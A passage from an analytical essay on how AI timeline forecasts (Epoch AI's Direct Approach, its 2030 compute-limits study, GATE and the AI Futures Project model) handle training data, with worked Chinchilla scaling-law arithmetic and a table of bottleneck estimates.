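Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 uses a test of imitation instead of Cotra's comparison with the brain. Under this approach, transformative AI arrives when a language model can write scientific papers that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the reasoning as a game in which a judge reads text until 90% sure who wrote it. The judge needs more text when the model is better.

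The model uses the Chinchilla loss formula to link the imitation to compute, so it includes data as the number of training tokens, D. But it places no limit on D and uses the formula only to calculate how many FLOP the imitation requires. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms, and dates transformative AI to the year when effective FLOP exceed that requirement. With the default settings, the median is 2029 and the chance by 2030 is 57%. Epoch AI presents these figures as an illustration of what the trends imply, not as its overall view.

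A reader can recover the dataset from the model's central values. The judge should need about 21,000 tokens to identify the machine, and people need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge would, so a perfect judge should need about 400. A perfect judge collects evidence at a rate equal to the model's excess loss, the part of its loss that more parameters and more text could remove. Being 90% sure takes evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2. The excess loss must therefore fall to:

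2.2 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0055

With DeepMind's published constants, the cheapest way to get there takes about 1e34 FLOP and 2e18 tokens, which is 7,000 times the estimated stock of public text. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected give about 8e31 FLOP and just over 1e16 tokens, or 40 times the stock. (This is why, as Convergence Analysis reports, correcting the constants brings the forecast closer.)

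If training data were limited to 300 trillion tokens, the compute requirement would be infinite instead of 8e31 FLOP. With the corrected constants, the data term of the formula alone would be about 0.0106, nearly twice the total that the test allows, so no model of any size could pass.

Nobody should take that calculation literally, because an excess loss of 0.0055 is far below anything in the experiments behind the formula. Epoch AI treats the method's result as an upper bound, so it shifts the compute requirement down by several orders of magnitude. The formula also wasn't built for scarce data. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that researchers calibrated such laws on plentiful data that the model sees only once. The variable D doesn't distinguish a trillion different tokens from a hundred billion repeated ten times. Epoch AI itself warned that the law came from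 internet text, not scientific work. Still, the calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on data even when it doesn't account for whether that data exists.

### Data as one of four limits on growth to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI did ask. It studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and treated data as one of four things that might stop it. For each, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that the supply would allow:

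| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Electric power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency (the minimum time to process each batch of data) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Its estimate of the limit from data is by far the most uncertain, and the low end of the range is below 2e29 FLOP. Data could therefore become the constraint before 2030, though Epoch AI doesn't expect it to.

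The estimate starts from about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, 30 times the largest known training dataset of the time. A training run that used all of this text and scaled parameters in proportion would use about 900 times as much compute, or 8e28 FLOP. That is less than half the compute needed for the headline figure, so the rest has to come from training on images and video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens.

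It is unclear whether data from other media would teach a language model as much as text does, because Epoch AI found too little research on learning across media. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP uses about 820 trillion tokens, so the forecast for 2030 already relies on data whose value nobody has established. The top of the range requires even more optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's illustration combines high estimates for every medium, assumes that the total doubles by 2030, and has the model train for ten passes over the data left after filtering.

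Epoch AI left synthetic data out of these figures, although it thought such data would probably help. Its rough calculation suggests that generating a synthetic dataset would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. At today's growth rate of fivefold a year, a developer's compute doubles in about five months. If synthetic data works as well as this assumes, a shortage of data would only slightly increase the compute required. But nobody had yet shown the method working in the main training of a frontier model. It also depends on being able to check the results, and is most convincing for mathematics and code.

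The study shows that a forecaster can put data on the same scale as power and chips, which suggests that leaving it out of the other models was a choice. However, the study covers only whether large training runs are possible, not what they would achieve. It also measures data in tokens, so it can't show whether anyone will have the year-long tasks in Cotra's longer anchors.

### GATE and the AI Futures Project's model

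Epoch AI's next large model is closer to Davidson's. *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy to show how advances "in compute, algorithms, and automation" affect growth, investment and consumption. Data is not listed among those advances. As Epoch AI describes the central loop, investment pays for more computation, which is used to train and run more capable AI, which automates more work. The results include economic growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, during a period of automation lasting roughly a decade.

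In that loop, spending on computation increases capability. If useful data grew more slowly than spending, each further dollar would buy less automation, and growth would rise later and more slowly. A user who expects this could approximate it by assuming a higher training requirement or slower progress in algorithms. Either assumption would delay automation, but wouldn't capture a shortage that affects only some jobs, such as a lack of hospital records when computer code is plentiful.

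The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. It traces a line of earlier work from Cotra's report through Davidson's model and GATE. The project also measures progress in effective compute, which has no separate factor for data, so better data again has to count as better software.

The project treats the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. The two releases were about two and a half years apart, so even if physical compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 50-fold. The remaining factor of about 200 counts as "software", which includes new algorithms, practice on checkable problems, purchased expert work and cleaner text. The figure doesn't separate these. If data supplied much of the software gain, the forecast depends on developers finding more improvements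 of the same kind. A data shortage would appear in the model only as slower software progress, and only after forecasters had measured the slowdown and changed the rate.
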